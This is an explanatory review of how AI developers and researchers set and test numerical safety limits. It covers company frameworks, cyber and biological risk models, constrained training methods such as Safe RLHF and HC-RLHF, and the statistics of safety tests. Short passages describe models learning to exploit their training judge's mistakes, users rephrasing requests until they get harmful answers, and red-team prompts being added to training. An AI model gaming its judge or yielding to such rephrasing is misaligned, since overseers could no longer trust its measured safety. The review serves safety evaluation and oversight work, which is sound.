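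Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could have improved a good deal using only existing practices.

Adopting each other's best practices would help companies least on thresholds. A company that combined them all would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerances and thresholds, compared with 75 per cent on governance. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

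Stelling and colleagues also found mechanisms for independent oversight largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Commitments to outside testing can be conditional. OpenAI, for instance, commits to independent evaluation of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

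The criteria behind these scores follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and his colleagues, so the assessors were partly marking companies against their own group's idea of good practice. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since. But the low marks for unmeasurable wording don't depend much on whose idea of good practice is used, and that criticism is stronger now that xAI has removed its numbers.

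Legal penalties may not encourage precision either. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises a rate below 5 per cent can plainly break its promise. One that promises "appropriate" safeguards has much more room to argue. (The threat of fines probably doesn't explain xAI's change by itself, since the version it wrote for the Californian law still had both numbers.)

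Even an exact limit in a published framework is evidence only of what the company committed to do, and its practice may be stricter or looser. For example, when xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the model's MASK results did not raise serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. As ailabwatch pointed out, the MASK limit in xAI's framework had no exception for coding models.

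## Risk modelling: working back from tolerable harm to a threshold

How much harm a limit such as 1 harmful answer in 20 permits depends on how many people ask dangerous questions and what they can do with the answers. Risk modellers try to account for both by starting with a tolerable amount of harm and working back to a limit.

### Why risk should inform capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies set capability thresholds by asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and mostly neglect how likely that harm is. A threshold chosen this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also be too lax without anyone noticing.

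One proposal has three steps. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, for example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It then builds a risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to that harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and from then on the company mainly tests what its AI systems can do.

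If a company measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, it can see whether it is accepting far more risk in one area than in the other. Setting the tolerable level of harm first also commits the company to a limit. A company that estimates the risk of a finished model before deciding how much risk is acceptable has a strong incentive to accept whatever it finds.

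Many industries compare risk estimates directly with a limit before each major decision. Koessler and colleagues do not yet recommend relying on this for AI, because the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about potential attackers. A hard limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and the uncertainty would make such estimates easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, having different experts estimate different steps of an attack.

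For now, they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. But this leaves a sizeable gap, because a company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates or the capability brought substantial benefits. The estimates are so uncertain that reasons to distrust them are easy to find.

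### How much harm is tolerable?

The AI literature often borrows examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

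Regulators disagree widely about the acceptable risk of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so anyone who copies one from another industry still has to justify the choice of industry.

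Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, but only 1 in 10 million for one with a hundred. The allowed probability falls by a factor of a hundred when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten. Under a limit on expected harm alone, it would fall only by a factor of ten, because one large disaster would count the same as many small accidents with the same total deaths.

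AI also differs from these industries in the kind of danger it poses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation safety is mostly about unintentional failures. AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse, and attackers can adapt to safeguards.

The harm levels in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) are a possible starting point for severity. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final RAISE Act's definition closely matches California's. The alert says the governor signed the act in March 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027. The wording Wiley quotes requires the harm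 to come from a single incident.

These figures are political choices. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 casualties, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and in Britain's National Risk Register, "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The laws leave out probability, and companies have not supplied it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability.

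### From a yearly limit to a violation rate: an illustration

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a regulator takes the $1 billion incident from the statutes and decides that an AI model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident each year. The tolerated harm is then $1 million a year on average.

Suppose also that people send the model one million dangerous requests a year, and that each harmful answer adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a $1 billion attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the model answered every request, the expected harm would be:

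1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × $1 billion = $100 million a year.

Expected harm stays within the tolerated $1 million only if the model answers at most 1 per cent of the requests, so its maximum violation rate is 1 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent would allow $5 million of expected harm.

A tenfold error in any input changes the answer tenfold:

| Input changed | New value | Maximum violation rate |
|---|---|---|
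| None | – | 1% |
| Dangerous requests per year | 10 million | 0.1% |
| Added chance of an attack per harmful answer | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| Damage per attack | $100 million | 10% |
| Tolerated probability of an incident | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |

Errors can also compound. If the number of requests and the added chance per answer are both ten times higher than assumed, the limit falls to 0.01 per cent. If both are ten times lower, the model could answer every dangerous request and stay within the tolerated harm.

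The regulator must also specify whether the limit is a share of dangerous requests or of all queries, because the same number of harmful answers gives very different rates. In this example, a limit of 1 per cent of dangerous requests permits 10,000 harmful answers a year. People send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). For a model that receives one billion queries a day, those 10,000 answers are about 1 in every 36 million queries.

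The limit also has to account for repeated attempts. The same study found that models trained to follow instructions gave harmful responses to many queries when researchers sampled repeatedly, even without jailbreaks. If each of the million requests in the example came from someone willing to try ten times, and each try had an independent chance of success, the limit per try would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

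### Expected harm from cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues attempt this kind of calculation, using real data where they can find it. They follow a six-step method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025): define scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the harm without AI, choose tests that indicate dangerous ability, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results.

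They apply the formula for expected harm (attempts times probability of success times damage, minus the harm without AI) to each route and add up the results. A final multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for access through a public online service, less than 1 for a more restricted release, and 2 for publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it.

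For cyber attacks, they start from an external estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack. For phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, which comes to $80 billion a year.

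They then estimate what would happen if the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They assume that it would lead to 16 million more phishing attempts, a 20 per cent increase, and that 12 per cent of these would succeed. This would add $19.2 billion in damage. The estimate assumes that existing attackers keep their old success rate. If their rate also rose to 12 per cent, the added damage would be $35.2 billion.

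The ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three quarters comes from common crimes such as phishing and business email fraud, and about $18 billion from sophisticated intrusions into company networks. The table shows how the total changes with the form of release and the starting estimate of cybercrime damage.

| Form of release | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
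|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public online access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

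Anterola and colleagues compare these results with the $1 billion figure in SB 53. The result for public access exceeds that figure in every column. To get below it at the central estimate, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the law refers to a single incident and their totals cover a full year. Millions of small frauds could add up to more than $1 billion without any of them being catastrophic. A regulator who shares the Dutch aversion to large accidents would want separate figures for sophisticated attacks. The totals also leave out defensive uses of AI, which could reduce the damage, especially from common crimes.

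### The proposed cyber floor

The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is much simpler than the harm calculation. It uses a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take control. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The developer must fix the number of trials in advance, and each trial gives the model a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Models get further with a larger budget.

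No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues treat this change from no successes to some as a natural place for a threshold, and argue that it is easier to defend than a specific success rate such as 5 per cent.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky result from triggering it. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success in any number of trials puts the lower end above zero. In ten trials, for example, one success gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. To prevent this, the rule would need a minimum success rate or a minimum number of successes.

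Anterola and colleagues base the floor on the observed jump in ability, not on the harm calculation, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They estimate that public access to a model with no completions would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, since most of the harm comes from common crimes. Working back strictly from $1 billion would therefore restrict models well below the proposed floor. The $49.9 billion estimate may be too high for a weaker model, however, because it keeps the assumptions about common crimes used for Mythos Preview.

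The April models have already crossed this floor, so it can no longer separate the most capable models from one another. Anterola and colleagues suggest higher floors for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. They name possible tests but do not set a pass mark.

### Why biology yielded no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

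In this structure, the hardest stages do the most to limit the overall chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each of two stages that mostly require information and a 10 per cent chance at each of three that require physical work. The chance of completing all five stages is 1 in 4,000. An AI model that made both information stages certain would raise it to 1 in 1,000, and most attempts would still fail at the physical stages.

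But some stages can offer several routes. If an attacker has two independent ways to acquire materials, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. Laboratory automation and biological design tools may also make the physical stages easier, so multiplying the probabilities of each stage could become less reassuring over time.

Anterola and colleagues do not put real numbers into this model. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate each of these, but there is no record of outcomes to check the estimates against. In cybercrime, researchers can correct a bad estimate with data on breaches and losses.

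Tests of AI models do not fill the gap either. Questions about planning an attack have become too easy to distinguish the leading models, and no public test covers the later physical stages. Anthropic has come closest to a full test, with trials that measure how much a model helps people write a complete protocol. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

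Anterola and colleagues therefore specify only what a future floor should require, which is evidence that AI substantially raises the probability of success at the physical stages, with the uncertainty stated. Nobody has yet produced that evidence in a form that several companies accept.

### A limit on the rate of progress for AI research

AI systems that automate AI research raise a different problem, because there is no single route by which they could cause harm. They could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare defences. As this has never happened before, Anterola and colleagues think modelling the expected harm is infeasible, so they set a limit on the speed of progress instead.

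The number comes from existing company policies. Anthropic's threshold refers to twice the normal rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's to five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress. At twice the normal rate, a company gains one extra month of progress per month for a year. At five times the normal rate, it gains four extra months per month for three months.

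The proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The trend has to come from a fixed past period, since otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising it and no model would ever reach the threshold. The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier, a gain of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times the trend rate, well below five. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic had gained roughly seven extra months of progress, compared with the 12 that the threshold represents. The scores are approximate and come from Anthropic's own version of the index.

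This limit is easier to calculate than the cyber estimate, but it is not tied to a tolerated level of harm. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding version so that every company could accept it. Another drawback is that a model can be scored only after it exists, and a rise in the index might come from more computing power rather than automated research. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify extra caution whatever its cause.

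### Are the inputs just guesses?

Many of the inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten types of cyber attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they give no source for the release multipliers. They defend this approach by arguing that other people can audit a stated guess. For each main input, they list its current status, the evidence that would improve it and who might supply that evidence. An insurer with data on ransomware claims, for example, could challenge the ransomware figures.

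This is a good reason to publish the calculation, but it does not make the result reliable enough to serve as a legal limit. Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, because this holds across the whole range of estimates for cybercrime damage. However, they test the main uncertainties mostly one at a time. The added harm falls to about $0.55 billion if total cybercrime damage is at the low end of the range, defensive AI cancels all the added harm from common crimes, and sophisticated attacks succeed 8.4 per cent of the time, which is the paper's own alternative to the 60 per cent in its main calculation. This combination may be unlikely, but a regulator would need an estimate of its probability.

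For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts, on one attack scenario, and tried using language models as estimators to produce figures at scale. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, an established method that draws many random combinations of the inputs to show the range of possible results. Anterola and colleagues left that step for later work and published single figures rather than ranges.

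Better simulation cannot replace missing measurements. The estimate for vetted customers is below $1 billion only because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting removes more than 99 per cent of the exposure. If it removed 95 per cent, the added harm would be about $3.4 billion a year instead of $0.32 billion, and the model would exceed the limit. An auditor could partly measure how well vetting works by trying to open accounts under false identities.

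## Training experiments: making a model meet a threshold

A safety limit affects a model only once the developer builds it into training or into the system that delivers the model's answers. Since 2023, researchers have published methods for doing this, mostly using small models. The methods have been fairly successful at meeting a chosen numerical limit, but less successful at ensuring that the number reflects harm.

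### Safe RLHF

In ordinary training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns, by trial and error, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both usefulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead used a separate score for each.

Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

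Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one, so zero marks the boundary. Ideally, every possible answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage, can't easily guarantee that, so the researchers limited the average cost instead.

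### How the multiplier works

During training, each answer's overall score is its reward minus its cost times a multiplier, λ. This looks like a fixed penalty, except that λ changes as training goes on. The simplest rule is:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit),

with λ never allowed below zero. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the measured average cost is 0.12, λ is 1.0 and the step size is 10. The new multiplier is 1.0 + 10 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 1.7.

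Changing the multiplier λ can change which answers training favours. For example, a risky answer might have a helpfulness of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, while a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a cost of 0. The risky answer scores 0.3 when λ is 1.0, which beats the refusal's 0.2, but it scores −0.12 and loses when λ is 1.7. If the average cost then drops to 0.03, λ falls to 1.5 and helpfulness counts for more again.

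A moving multiplier also corrects the overshoot in the earlier example, where a fixed weight of 1/9 was too small once the squared distance between the two targets doubled. Starting at 1/9, the multiplier would rise to about 0.57, which brings the safety loss back to the limit of 0.81.

Dai and colleagues use a version of the rule that adjusts the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. With the numbers above, it would give about 2.0 instead of 1.7. They also divide the combined training objective by 1 + λ, so when λ is 1.7, helpfulness gets 37 per cent of the weight and cost gets 63 per cent. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

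Ramirez and colleagues compared a moving multiplier with fixed penalties on a small classification task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target. The resulting classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent with the penalty that came closest, and training took about 5 per cent longer.

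They point out that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that worked. They claim only that a step size is easier to choose, because a poor step size usually slows training, while a poor weight changes the problem being solved.

The multiplier λ can swing back and forth because the cost is measured on small batches of answers, which makes it noisy. The simple update rule also never settles on the cosine problem described earlier, where no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues got the right solution by damping the updates, but this adds another setting to tune. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can meet the limit.

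### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers about as often as safe ones on their test prompts. They trained it in three rounds, limiting average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set.

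By the end, the share of answers that human labellers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model's helpfulness, scored from human comparisons using the chess rating system Elo, also rose by 364 points. On the usual scale, that means its answers would beat the original model's about 89 per cent of the time.

To test whether the moving multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF, in comparisons judged by GPT-4. This is decent evidence that the moving multiplier helps, at least compared with a coarse set of fixed weights.

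The fall to 2.45 per cent is harder to attribute to the limit, because each round also added new prompts and newly labelled answers. The limit may also have held back helpfulness, even though helpfulness rose. Alpaca had learned only from example answers, so training on human preferences would probably have made it more helpful with or without a limit. Measuring the limit's effect requires comparing two models whose training differed only in the limit. The paper's closest comparison is with a model trained without a limit on single overall preferences, which became more helpful but improved much less in safety. However, that model was also trained on different labels.

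### Why a limit on the average is weak

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Nine are very safe, with a harm score of −2 each, and one is badly harmful, with a score of 10. The average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of zero despite the harmful answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their experiments, a model trained with a limit on the average stopped becoming safer once it had met the limit, although it was still prone to unsafe answers.

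| Quantity limited to zero | Value in the example | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.8 | Yes |
| Cost of every answer | 10 for the worst answer | No |
| Average cost of the worst fifth of answers | 4 | No |

A stricter limit on the average helps only somewhat. If the nine safe answers had a cost of −4.5 each, the average would be −3.05, and the model would meet even the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used. Training could lower the average this far by making the harmless answers more cautious, without making the harmful one any safer.

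Peng, Guo and colleagues aim for the stronger condition in the table's second row, which they call being "critically safe" and which requires every answer in the data to have a cost of zero or less. Cautious answers elsewhere then can't make up for a harmful one. But this condition depends heavily on the cost model scoring each answer correctly. If the cost model wrongly flags a harmless answer about kitchen knives, training has to remove that answer too. An occasional false alarm matters much less when the limit is on the average cost.

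### Limits on the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the whole range of costs for the model in training with the range for a reference model, normally the version from before this stage of training. The comparison amounts to sorting each model's answers from lowest cost to highest and comparing the two lists rank by rank. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, it is at least as safe by any weighted average in which worse answers count at least as much as better ones, including the plain average and the average of the worst few per cent. Developers can choose the weights to control a particular part of the range. For a medical service, they might put nearly all the weight on the worst answers, while for a general assistant they could spread it more evenly.

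The constraint that RAD uses in training is weaker than the rank-by-rank comparison. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model has a lower cost, counts the other ranks as zero, and requires the total to reach a minimum. Suppose the reference model has nine answers at a cost of 0 and one at 4, and the new model has nine at −2 and one at 10. The average improvement counted this way is 1.8, so the new model would satisfy a minimum of 1 even though its worst answer is much worse than the reference model's. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues note that a positive total does not by itself prove that one model is safer at every rank. If all the weight were on the worst tenth of answers, the new model would fail, because its improvement there is zero.

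In the paper's experiments, RAD gave less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. The advantage also held on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, which is useful evidence because success on familiar prompts may not carry over to new ones. The limit is still relative, like most of AILuminate's grades.

### High-confidence training

Even if the average is the right thing to limit, a developer can only estimate it from a sample, and a model can do well on a sample by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues designed a method called HC-RLHF to account for this, in the 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints introduced earlier. It divides the prompts into a set for training and a set for a final safety test.

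Training uses a pessimistic version of the limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of costs ≤ τ.

The standard deviation measures how widely the costs vary. K grows with the confidence required and shrinks with larger samples. Training checks the model against the threshold repeatedly on the same data, which makes an unsafe model more likely to pass by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues therefore make K larger than a single check would need, multiplying one part of the usual margin by 4 and the other by 2. For example, with batches of 100 answers, 4,000 test prompts and 90 per cent confidence, K is about 0.56. If the standard deviation is 2, the average cost has to be about 1.1 below the threshold.

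In the safety test, the finished model answers the prompts held out from training, and the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Under the method's assumptions, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a level the developer chooses, set at 10 per cent in the experiments.

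The option to return nothing is important because ordinary training always produces a model, however bad. The proof counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, but the developer still has to decide what to do next. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to the base model, which may be less safe than the one that failed.

### The origin of the idea

The method comes from a general framework that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. In standard machine learning, the designer gives an algorithm a goal and hopes the result behaves acceptably. In their framework, the user defines undesirable behaviour, and the designer has to supply an algorithm that avoids it with high probability. The algorithm has to work with many definitions, because the user may know much more about the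 possible harm than the designer.

One of their examples concerns students' grades. They applied three standard methods to data from 43,303 students and found that the average prediction error differed between men and women, according to an overview from the University of Massachusetts. A university using the framework could define a gap above a certain size as undesirable, and the algorithm would return a predictor only if it found with enough confidence that the gap was smaller.

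A safety test on grade predictions compares them with the grades students actually got. HC-RLHF has no such record of harm, so its test has to rely on the cost model's scores. The statistical argument is the same in both cases, but for HC-RLHF the conclusion is about those scores, which are less reliable than recorded grades.

### Results for HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained three models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which have roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They compared the results with Safe RLHF. On 100 new prompts, they used the language model GPT-4o-mini to choose the better answer in each pair:

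| Model | Quality compared | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF came out ahead on both qualities, although with 100 prompts the leads in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce.

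HC-RLHF's lead in helpfulness is odd because it has the tighter limit, and tightening a limit can't raise the best reward a model can achieve within it. The extra helpfulness must come from something else, possibly the training algorithm. HC-RLHF uses a different algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, which may have brought it closer to the best model achievable within its limit. If so, some of its lead in harmlessness may also have little to do with the pessimistic limit.

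Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tested the thresholds more directly on LLaMA3.2-3B. They set τ to 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 in turn, trained on 72,000 prompts and checked the finished models on a large separate set. Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They ran each method only once per threshold, so the result shows that the pessimistic limit can help, but not how often it does.

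They also repeated HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with a threshold of zero, and it never returned an unsafe model. That is consistent with the promised maximum rate of 10 per cent, but 30 runs are barely enough to rule out a higher rate. Every model passed its safety test, so the method never had to return "No Solution Found". A stricter threshold would have tested the method better, because the guarantee matters most when some of the models are unsafe.

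### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average cost, so safety compensation can still occur. Suppose a model's costs on the 4,000 test prompts followed the pattern in the earlier example, with nine costs of −2 for every cost of 10. Its upper confidence bound would be about −0.7, so it would pass with a limit of zero despite answering one prompt in ten harmfully. The pessimistic limit used in training discourages this pattern because the harmful answers increase the standard deviation, but the proof covers only the final test.

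Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on safety labels as well as rankings, and the labels tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues dropped the labels and trained only on rankings, which show which of two answers is worse but not whether either is acceptable. Adding 5 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged, so nothing in the training objective makes zero the right place for a limit. The threshold of −12 is stricter than −4, but neither corresponds to a known rate of harmful answers.

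Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Safety training itself changes that mix, because people who want harmful answers will rephrase their requests until something works.

### Limits applied after training

A developer can also enforce a limit on a model's answers without changing the model. In *MultiRisk* (2025), the system scores each answer on two kinds of harmfulness and on uncertainty, and withholds it if any score is above its threshold. The method chooses the thresholds so that all three risks stay within set limits and the answers remain as helpful as possible. Across a wide range of limits, it lost less helpfulness than an established method for controlling several risks.

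*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the multiplier in this setting. In one version, the model writes several complete answers and the system picks the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. Since the model's parameters stay fixed, the developer only has to find λ, and the calculation has a single best solution. That λ solves the problem of maximizing reward under a limit on average cost when the system chooses between complete answers, but it is only a reasonable guess when the system steers the model word by word. Choosing between complete answers worked best of the methods that leave the model unchanged, and came close to methods that retrain it.

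These methods let a developer change the limit without retraining the model. But picking the best of 16 answers requires generating all 16, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can run it without the selection step. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has to train the model to meet the limit.

### One family of judges

Many of these experiments depend on data and scoring models from the Safe RLHF group, so they are less independent than they look. *MultiRisk* measures helpfulness with one of the group's reward models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses the group's reward and cost models to train under a limit on average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their own scoring models, but they used preference data from a team that overlaps with the Safe RLHF group. RAD's main tests use the same data. If the original labels have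 a blind spot, most of this research probably shares it.

The cost model's known error rate is also high compared with the limits people care about. Dai and colleagues report that the version trained on all three rounds of data classified 86 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or harmful. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, then out of 1,000 answers, 25 of them harmful, it would catch about 21 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 138 safe ones. The measured violation rate would be 16 per cent, when the true rate was 2.5 per cent. A developer who trained a model until the cost model showed an acceptable violation rate would mostly be removing harmless answers. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in their headline figure by having people label the final answers.

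Training against a judge can also make the judge less reliable, because the model learns to exploit its mistakes. The HC-RLHF results may show this. For Qwen2.5-3B, the trained reward model rated HC-RLHF's answer as more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 92 per cent of cases where both were safe, while GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF's answer in only 57 per cent of its helpfulness comparisons. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so the gap may have other causes, but it is a good reason not to use the training judge to decide whether the model has passed.

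The other large uncertainty is how model size affects the results. The models whose results are described in most detail have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the August 2026 experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. Models of this size can produce insults or bad advice, but they know too little to give much help with a sophisticated cyber attack. A more capable model has more dangerous knowledge to withhold, so its developer may have to give up more useful answers to stay within the same limit. But it may also be better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones, which would reduce that loss. An experiment could separate these effects by training models of several sizes with and without the same limit, and having people judge the answers to prompts from a different source.

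## Test statistics: what a passed safety test shows

A developer who has trained a model to stay within a limit still has to show that it does. A test covers hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users may send billions, so even a perfect result leaves some doubt about the true violation rate. Statisticians can quantify that doubt if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will type and the grader makes no mistakes. In practice neither condition holds, and the resulting errors can be larger than the sampling error.

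### How many clean answers a limit needs

Suppose a model gives a forbidden response to a share p of prompts. The chance that it gives none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a model this bad would rarely produce a clean result, so a tester who sees one can rule out p with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate that the tester can't rule out is the upper confidence bound, which solves

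(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Claim about the violation rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Under 1 in a million | About 3 million |

A single violation raises the requirement. With one violation, a tester needs 93 prompts instead of 59 to support "under 1 in 20".

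The rule gives only a loose upper bound on a model's success rate when a test is too expensive to repeat many times. The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on whether a model can complete a 32-step attack, and they report results from ten trials per model. If a model fails all ten, the upper bound is about 26 per cent, so it might still succeed a quarter of the time.

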